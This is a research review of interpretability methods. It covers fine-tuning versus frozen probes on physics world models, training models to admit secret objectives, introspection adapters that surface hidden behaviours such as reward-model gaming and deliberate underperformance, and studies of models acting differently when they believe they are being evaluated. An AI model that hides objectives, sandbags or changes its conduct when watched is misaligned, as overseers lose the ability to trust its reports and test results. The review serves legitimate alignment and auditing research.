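Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for a new task. Some researchers use it to test what a model already represented. If the model can output a piece of information after a little extra training, they infer that it represented that information beforehand. Unlike passive reading, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the researchers examine a different model from the one they started with.

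In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Their models predict orbits and fluids rather than language, which limits what the results can show about chatbots. But in physics, researchers can calculate the right answer and compare every method with it.

### Reading the force on a planet

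The orbital experiment repeats one from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, and became very accurate. Its training data never included forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Internò and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's activations encode this force anyway.

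Their preferred method trains a linear probe on the frozen model to predict the force at the next time step, with the same weights for every step. A probe with separate weights for each step scored higher, but it could have been computing part of the physics itself. The researchers compared their probe with a nonlinear probe, fine-tuning of the last layer, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights. The table shows how well each method predicted the true force in 50 tests on orbital systems outside the range of the training data.

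| Method | Model weights changed | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on positions only | None | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on activations | None | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on activations | None | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | Last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The linear probe did much better on activations than on positions, so the model had done some of the computation itself. The figure of 0.91 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer using the same 50 tests that produced it. The correlation after full fine-tuning varied widely (0.05 ± 0.35).

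To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared the model before and after full fine-tuning. The weights changed by less than 2% in the first five layers and by around 10% in the next six. In these deeper layers, a measure of similarity between the old and new activations fell below 0.2, where 1 means essentially the same. Among the 20% of neurons whose weights changed most, the researchers looked for the one that best tracked each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but hardly changed for mass.

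The paper concludes that fine-tuning erased the model's information about speed and distance. A drop of 0.15 in the best single neuron shows a loss, but "erased" is too strong, because the information could be spread over many neurons. Training a new linear probe for distance on all the tuned model's activations would test this more directly. The original model still exists as long as someone keeps a copy of its weights, but researchers risk drawing conclusions about it from tests on the altered copy.

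### When retraining hides a failure

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it was. In a simulated supernova, the original models predicted the next state of the gas poorly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, which is worse than always answering zero (100%). Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The model learned to estimate the energy during the test, so anyone who saw only the 18% figure might wrongly conclude that the original model had understood the explosion.

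A useful control would be to fine-tune a network with random weights on the same examples. If its error also fell to about 18%, the result would not be evidence of what the original model knew.

### Was the retraining to blame?

Internò and colleagues trained their nonlinear probe on frozen activations, so it cannot have overwritten what it measured, although they group nonlinear probes with fine-tuning as "invasive" methods that do. It did about as well as the linear probe on orbits. In the supernova test its error was 125%, so it exposed the model's failure too. The risk with a nonlinear probe is instead that it solves the task itself.

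Last-layer fine-tuning can't have damaged the activations that the linear probe read either, because those came from an earlier layer. It scored lower only because it was a worse way to extract the force.

Full fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, but it did little harm in the other fluid tests. For turbulent gas, the error was 41.2% after full fine-tuning and 36.9% with the linear probe. For a red supergiant star, the figures were 21.1% and 18.2%.

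The orbital comparison is also confounded by differences in the training data. The researchers trained the linear probe on 10,000 varied systems. For full fine-tuning, they copied Vafa and colleagues' dataset, which consists of the eight planets of our solar system with the force given at 1% of the points. All eight orbit the same star, so the star's mass never varied. The listed learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.001, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues found best and higher than any they tried. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 systems, or training the linear probe on the eight planets, would show how much of the damage came from retraining itself.

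Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data, particularly its single star mass, but that doesn't fit the damage they found. A star mass that never varies can't help the model distinguish a strong force from a weak one, whereas distance can. Fine-tuning should therefore have preserved distance at the expense of mass.

The way the forces were scaled is a more likely cause. Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, and most of the planets have nearly circular orbits. For the Earth, whose orbit has an eccentricity e of 0.017, the weakest force of the year is

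((1 − e) / (1 + e))² = (0.983 / 1.017)² ≈ 0.93

A model could ignore distance, always predict a strength close to 1, and be nearly right. But this can't be the full explanation, because the tuned model also got directions wrong in the solar system. Its predictions for Jupiter correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

### What the fine-tuning test was meant to measure

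Vafa and colleagues studied how a model learns rather than what its activations contain. A model given a few examples of a new task must extrapolate from them. If it has a good internal model of the domain, its predictions should depend on the domain's true state, such as the position on an Othello board.

For Othello, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and looked at its answers for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores:

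respects the state = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishes states = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

The scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with no earlier training. Learning the game had therefore not made the model rely more on the board when it learned something new. The trained models tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same legal moves.

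Yet linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly from a similar transformer, and editing the model's representation of the board changed its moves. A model can therefore store information and use it for one task without using it to learn another. Similarly, a linear probe's correlation of 0.91 doesn't refute the finding that fine-tuning fails to produce Newton's law.

But Vafa and colleagues sometimes claim more than this, for example that the orbital model had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of a compact model of the world. The linear probe's success is a fair objection to that claim, because poor learning after fine-tuning doesn't show what the original model had represented.

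Narrow data cannot explain all of their results. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 9,000 systems with varied star masses and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different wrong formula, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law.

That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's orbit around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. To compensate, the researchers included two labelled points from every test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, but the formula was still wrong.

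The linear probe did not cleanly recover Newton's law either. The best formula for its predictions contained a 1/r² term, but also a leftover sine term. The simplest formula was

F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

which makes the force grow with distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers another explanation for the failure. In a simplified version of the task, transformers that received a long series of positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. Those that received only two positions learned something closer to Newton's mechanics. An ellipse and its timing are enough to determine a planet's acceleration. If a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the time for one orbit, then

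acceleration = 4π²a³ / (T²r²)

A model that fits ellipses could therefore contain enough information to predict the force, at least up to a factor of the planet's mass, without computing it. A linear probe might still pick up an approximation of the force.

### Training a model to admit a secret objective

Researchers fine-tune language models to report on themselves. Unlike an activation oracle, which leaves the target model unchanged, this fine-tuning alters the model being studied.

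In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a false answer and then admitted it when asked whether it had told the truth. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. None of the conversations involved a hidden objective.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret instruction in its system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost more. The prompt also told it never to reveal this. Afterwards they asked whether it had a secret objective and measured detection by F1:

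F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that were true, and recall, the share of secret objectives that the model admitted. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so its recall and F1 were 0. After self-report fine-tuning, its F1 was 0.98. The tuned model claimed a secret objective in at most 1% of trials where it had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

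The tuned model also differed in other ways. It gave false answers to 39% of new factual questions. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the system prompt called for secrecy, the model may have confessed partly because it had become less likely to follow the system prompt.

Li and colleagues doubt that the model revealed its objectives mainly because giving false answers had taught it to disobey, and one of their experiments supports them. They made two training sets from hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Both sets contained the same answers, but the admissions matched the model's beliefs in one and the truth in the other. Only the first set made the model substantially more likely to reveal its objectives. If the cause had been disobedience learned from giving false answers, both sets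 should have had this effect.

The model pursued the hidden objective with similar success rates before and after fine-tuning. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the original and fine-tuned models would pursue the same objective without an instruction.

In another test, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the tuned version answered the questions about the transcripts, and F1 was still 0.90. The tuned version computed its own activations from the transcript, so it cannot have been reporting on the original's internal state. It probably needed only access to the secret instruction and a tendency to repeat it. A separate model that monitored the tasks detected almost nothing, but the researchers had not shown it the system prompt. Giving an unrelated model the full transcript would be a fairer comparison.

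### One adapter for many models

A goal that a model learned in training is harder to report, because no prompt states it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained nearly 600 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) that made these versions describe their own behaviours. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

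The adapter was added to models it had not been trained on, the 56 organisms in AuditBench. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% with an activation oracle. Training the organisms not to confess had not removed the information the adapter needed.

The adapter was less successful at revealing the goal behind the behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a copy of the organism that tries to get high scores from reward models. This organism has 52 behaviours that serve the goal. The organism admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never named the goal.

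A simple formula shows why the adapter's reports are hard to attribute. If θ stands for the weights of the model under investigation and A for the adapter, then

report = f(question, θ + A)

The report may reflect something in θ or something the adapter brought with it. When the researchers added the adapter to the original Llama model, it often invented behaviours from its own training examples. In a test with two models that underperform on purpose, 33.0% of reports mentioned such underperformance, but so did 15.8% of reports from other organisms. One such report therefore multiplies the odds by only

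33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1

The adapter is the same for every model, though, so if two models receive the same question and correctly report different behaviours, the difference must come from θ. Even a simpler adapter, one fixed vector added at a single layer, made correct reports 2.4 times as common in Qwen3-14B. One vector can't contain a description of each model's behaviour, so it must have made information already in the models easier to express.

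The adapter's reports also depend on which behaviours the model already had when the adapter was trained. In two organisms that acquired a behaviour after the adapter's training, 22% and 26% of reports mentioned it. When the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour, only 8% and 10% did. Without an adapter, no reports mentioned it. A goal that a developer's model had from the start would therefore be harder to find than one added by later fine-tuning.

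### Is the tuned model still the same subject?

Belinda Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, points out that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, so that explanations that were correct before training become false. Researchers might then have to generate new labels as training proceeds. To check whether self-reports draw on special access, she proposes the kind of comparison used in the CHIVE experiments, in which a model has to explain itself better than a second model with the same resources can explain it.

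*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also compares probes on the frozen model with two kinds of adapter, all trained to report how fine-tuning had changed a model's behaviour. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with 13 kinds of harmful request. In many cases, any change was an unintended side effect. The table shows average scores, combining accuracy and F1 over two families of models.

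| Test | Always the commonest answer | Frozen probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter or a probe, the models' answers scored below 15, worse than random guessing. The frozen probe scored nearly as well as the adapters, and beat both in one test, without changing the model. A researcher who needs only a verdict of "safer" or "riskier" therefore has little reason to retrain the model. The adapters' main advantage is that they can also describe the change in words.

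Yoshida and colleagues then checked where the adapters' answers came from. They took pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier, gave both the same question, and patched activations from one into the other. The answer shifted most when they patched late layers at the position just before "safer" or "riskier". This confirms that the answer depends on the particular model, but a patch so close to the output may simply copy the answer across.

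A more informative patch replaced only what the earlier fine-tuning had added to the activations. This tended to move the new adapter's verdict in the expected direction. The effect on the standard adapter's verdict was smaller and sometimes in the wrong direction, so that adapter's correct verdicts may not depend directly on the change it was supposed to report.

An investigator can avoid much of this uncertainty by treating the tuned model's report as a hypothesis about the original. If a model with an adapter reports that it plays down fire risks, the investigator can remove the adapter and ask the original model about an overloaded socket. The answer is evidence about the original whether or not the tuned copy counts as the same subject. This works less well when the behaviour has a rare trigger that the report doesn't mention. A report that the model has no hidden goal also provides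 nothing specific to test.

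## Do models act differently when watched or questioned?

A passive probe doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because nothing the probe computes is fed back into the model. The model can react only to cues in its input, such as a sentence saying that researchers will grade its answers, and its training shapes how it reacts. People may behave differently when they know that someone is observing them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a reaction to text about observation, which could occur whether or not anyone was observing.

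Models can react differently to different cues. A model may treat a prompt as a test because it looks like one, as a multiple-choice question does. A prompt may include a statement that someone is watching, which could be true in an ordinary conversation as well as in a test. Asking a model about its own state also changes the input, even if the question doesn't mention tests or observers.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) shows that one sentence in the prompt can change how a specially trained model behaves. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning. When the prompt identified the model as one of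 this family, it added the symbol to 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. Stating that the conversation was an evaluation raised this to 94.3%, and stating that it was not lowered it to zero. The researchers recorded the answers in the same way each time and changed only the prompt.

### Steering test awareness

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, examined whether a model's internal representation of a test affects whether it carries out harmful requests. They used three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. They gave the models tasks that looked either real or made up, and used another language model to mark the parts of the reasoning that treated the task as a test or a hypothetical exercise. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the activations in these passages from those in ordinary reasoning.

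Because the labels came from what the models wrote, the probes may have partly learned to detect words about testing. In one published example, the probe flagged the word "testing", but it also flagged "even if they do", which contains no such word.

The researchers then used the probes to edit the models' parameters, which strengthened or weakened the models' representation of being tested. They measured compliance on 150 harmful tasks, each in two versions. For example, one version of a task asked for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other asked for one from "Test University". To comply, the model had to call a document-generating tool, so the researchers could count compliance automatically. The table shows how often each model complied.

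| Model | Version of the task | No edit | Weaker test awareness | Stronger test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real name | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Invented name | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real name | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented name | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real name | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented name | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

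Even without an edit, the models complied nearly twice as often when the name was invented. They may have done so simply because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful than one from Stanford, rather than because they were reacting to being tested.

Strengthening test awareness raised compliance in QwQ and Distill-Qwen by 15 to 20 percentage points. If models simply behaved better during tests, one would expect compliance to fall. The models may have treated the consequences as less real.

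In Qwen3, weakening test awareness roughly doubled compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the model's awareness of a possible test had been suppressing harmful actions. If so, strengthening that awareness should have lowered compliance, unless the effect was already at its maximum, but compliance rose slightly. Edits that weakened refusals in some other way could produce the same pattern, and testing random edits of the same strength would help rule this out. Some of the smaller changes may also be noise. On tasks with real names, strengthening awareness changed the outcome of only about three tasks in Qwen3, and weakening it changed only about four in Distill-Qwen.

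The title refers to the Hawthorne effect, but the experiment measures how the models react to the test, not to the probe. The prompts did not tell the models that anyone was reading their activations. The probe only supplied the direction for the edits that changed compliance.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates recognition from behaviour by training one kind of probe on the model's recognition of its situation and another on its choice of action. Steering with a recognition probe made a model organism act more as it did during tests, but it did not mention tests proportionally more often. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the test had no influence.

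The evidence on written statements of awareness is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues summarise studies in which adding or removing such statements changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on open reasoning models' answers.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what probes detect with what models write. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, which introduced either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In all six models tested (7 to 49 billion parameters), the best layer's probe distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when another model rated the responses for signs of test awareness on a scale from 0 to 3, at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The correlation between probe scores and these ratings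 never exceeded 0.19.

That correlation looks weaker than it is, because so few responses had a rating above 0. If a share p of the responses had the same positive rating and the rest had 0, even a probe that ranked them perfectly would have a rank correlation of only

√(3p(1 − p))

In Qwen3-32B, p was 5.3%, which gives a maximum of about 0.39. The probe reached 0.188, about half of that. But random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, and they did better than the probe in four of the six models. So the result is still poor evidence that the probe can predict which prompts will make a model mention a test.

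Adding the probe's direction to the activations made models write more about being tested. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. This doesn't show that the models were silently aware of a test before the edit.

The § symbol allows a more direct check of the probes, because it marks each answer in which the model organism treated the prompt as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They used methods built on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Over four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best J-lens readout 0.72 and the best activation oracle readout 0.63. On one set, all three were close to chance.

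These scores are low for an organism that responds to obvious cues such as answer formats. However, a missing symbol doesn't always mean that the organism failed to recognise a test, because it rarely used the symbol in tasks with tools, even when told in the prompt that they were evaluations.

### Telling a model that someone will judge it

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured how telling models about an observer affects their safety. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the added sentence said a grader would assess the response, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the sentence said the situation was real.

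A sentence that mentioned no observer made the models slightly more cautious than the sentence about a grader did, so the grader's effect can't be attributed to observation alone. Both sentences may have increased caution by making the request seem more serious. The effects also varied widely between models. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, although neither this framing nor the fourth changed the average over all 35 models by more than 0.1 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 had a statistically significant effect.

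A model can refuse less often without complying more often. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling a task hypothetical instead of real lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's outright refusal rate from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% against 11.4%), and ambiguous answers made up most of the difference.

The effect of steering seems to conflict with the grader experiment. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards "evaluation", the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "deployment" made the model safer. Matched random directions had no such effect. One possible explanation is that in a test, unlike in ordinary use, someone judges the answer and nothing real is at stake. A sentence about a grader emphasises the judging and might encourage caution. A direction built from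 many differences between tests and ordinary use might mostly reflect the lack of consequences, and so encourage compliance. This explanation would also fit QwQ and Distill-Qwen, but nobody has tested it.

The models' ability to recognise tests was moderate and depended heavily on format. The best of 37 models distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When benchmark formatting no longer indicated whether a transcript was a test, the best score was 0.622. Across six measures of test awareness and its effects, only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed. A model that recognises tests well therefore won't necessarily behave differently in them.

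Another experiment mentioned observers more explicitly but measured only style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious, and measured message length and word variety (the number of different words divided by the total). From the first round to the last, word variety rose by 24.9% when the prompt described university researchers monitoring the debate, and by 20.6% when it denied any monitoring. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

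The only significant difference in word variety (17.7%) was between monitoring by researchers and a prompt describing researchers as an audience that was not monitoring the debate. With this audience, messages averaged 1,239 characters, about 3% longer than in the other conditions. The experiment suggests that descriptions of an audience can affect style, but it provides no evidence about whether observation makes a model safer or more honest. The comparison between monitoring and no monitoring, which is the most relevant to the title, was inconclusive.

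### Asking a model how it feels

Asking a model whether it was being tested can give a different result from waiting for it to say so. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI figures in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards but mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases. The question itself may have led the model to consider that it was being tested.

Martorell and Bianchi measured how asking a model for a rating affects its activations. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and used their probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. After each response, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They read the probes during the response and again at the start of the model's answer to the rating question.

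A token at the start of an answer might score differently from a whole response even without the rating question. The researchers therefore compared the token at the start of the answer to the rating question with the token at the same position after the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to that second token. Scores at the start of consecutive responses normally had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 after the rating question.

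The scores shifted by the same median amount when the researchers asked about the length of the previous response instead of about feelings. The model may have been preparing to output a number instead of continuing the conversation, which is unlike anything in the probes' training examples. A shift of 3.1 standard deviations therefore doesn't mean the question made the model much happier or sadder.

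The ratings were related mainly to the activations the model computed after reading the question. The table gives the association between ratings and probe scores, averaged over the eight models. A value of 0.33 means that when the probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average 0.33 standard deviations higher.

| What the researchers compared | Range over the four states |
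|---|---|
| Rating and probe score before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Rating and probe score after the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

In the cases with a significant positive association, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings for all three rose.

Steering showed that the ratings were not arbitrary. Adding a probe's direction moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, with average effects of 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale. But a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. For example, a model's happiness rating might track the interest probe more closely than the happiness probe. Ratings did not become more specific in larger models, up to 27 billion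 parameters.

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their second probe score, taken after the question, may partly reflect the number the model is about to write, because they read it from the same token at which the model produces its rating. This could make the ratings look more closely tied to an emotional state after the question than they are, but the ratings are still a poor measure of the state before it.

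Psychologists have found similar problems in people. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which reporting an emotion changed the emotional response, and in which answers depended on a question's wording and context. The usual remedy is to add a comparison condition that is identical except that no one takes the measurement. The token after the real next message serves this purpose. This comparison is easier to make with language models than with people, who can't return to the state they were in before they heard a question.

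### Thinking of bread on request

Instructions can also change a model's activations without changing the words it writes. In an experiment devised by Jack Lindsey, researchers tell a model to copy a sentence such as "The bus was crowded, but I found a seat near the back" while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. They measure how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with bread, then compare this with the result when they tell the model not to think about bread.

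A 2026 replication found a gap between the "think" and "don't think" instructions in all 14 open models tested, which ranged from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. "Think" raised the concept above its usual level, while "don't think" left it near that level or slightly above. The gap showed no clear trend with model size.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They combined six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control). The measures included whether a model could, on request, represent a concept more or less strongly, or do so in only one part of the sentence. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, although many of the other models were larger and more capable. No model could confine a change in how strongly it represented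 a concept to a particular layer.

In two families of Olmo models, the score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training explicitly taught this skill. The models may have acquired it as they became better at following instructions in general.

A model could produce these results without access to its own activations. The prompt contains the word "bread", and attention can carry information from that word to the sentence the model is copying. Because both instructions name the concept, the gap shows that the model responds to the difference between "think" and "don't think". But it could do so just as it responds to any other instruction, without monitoring its internal state.

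*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such access. The method imitates neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. A model wrote a sentence, received a score calculated from its activations, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns. Most of the 42 scoring rules had no obvious relation to the meaning of the text. The researchers also ran matching sessions with random scores to account for changes unrelated to the feedback.

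Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than one point. But the capable writers did about as well when the researchers scored their sentences using a different model's activations, so the experiment found no clear advantage from a model's access to its own states. The writers could learn from the feedback which sentences scored highly.

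The researchers then fixed the sentence, so that a model could change the score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, there was a small but consistent difference of up to 2 points between scores under the instructions to raise and to lower them.

Models can readily strengthen a concept that the prompt names, as in the bread experiment, but most can't use a numerical score to move their activations in a direction that nobody has described. These results are for models whose weights stay fixed during the experiment. Training a model on a probe's readings can make that probe less informative about the model.
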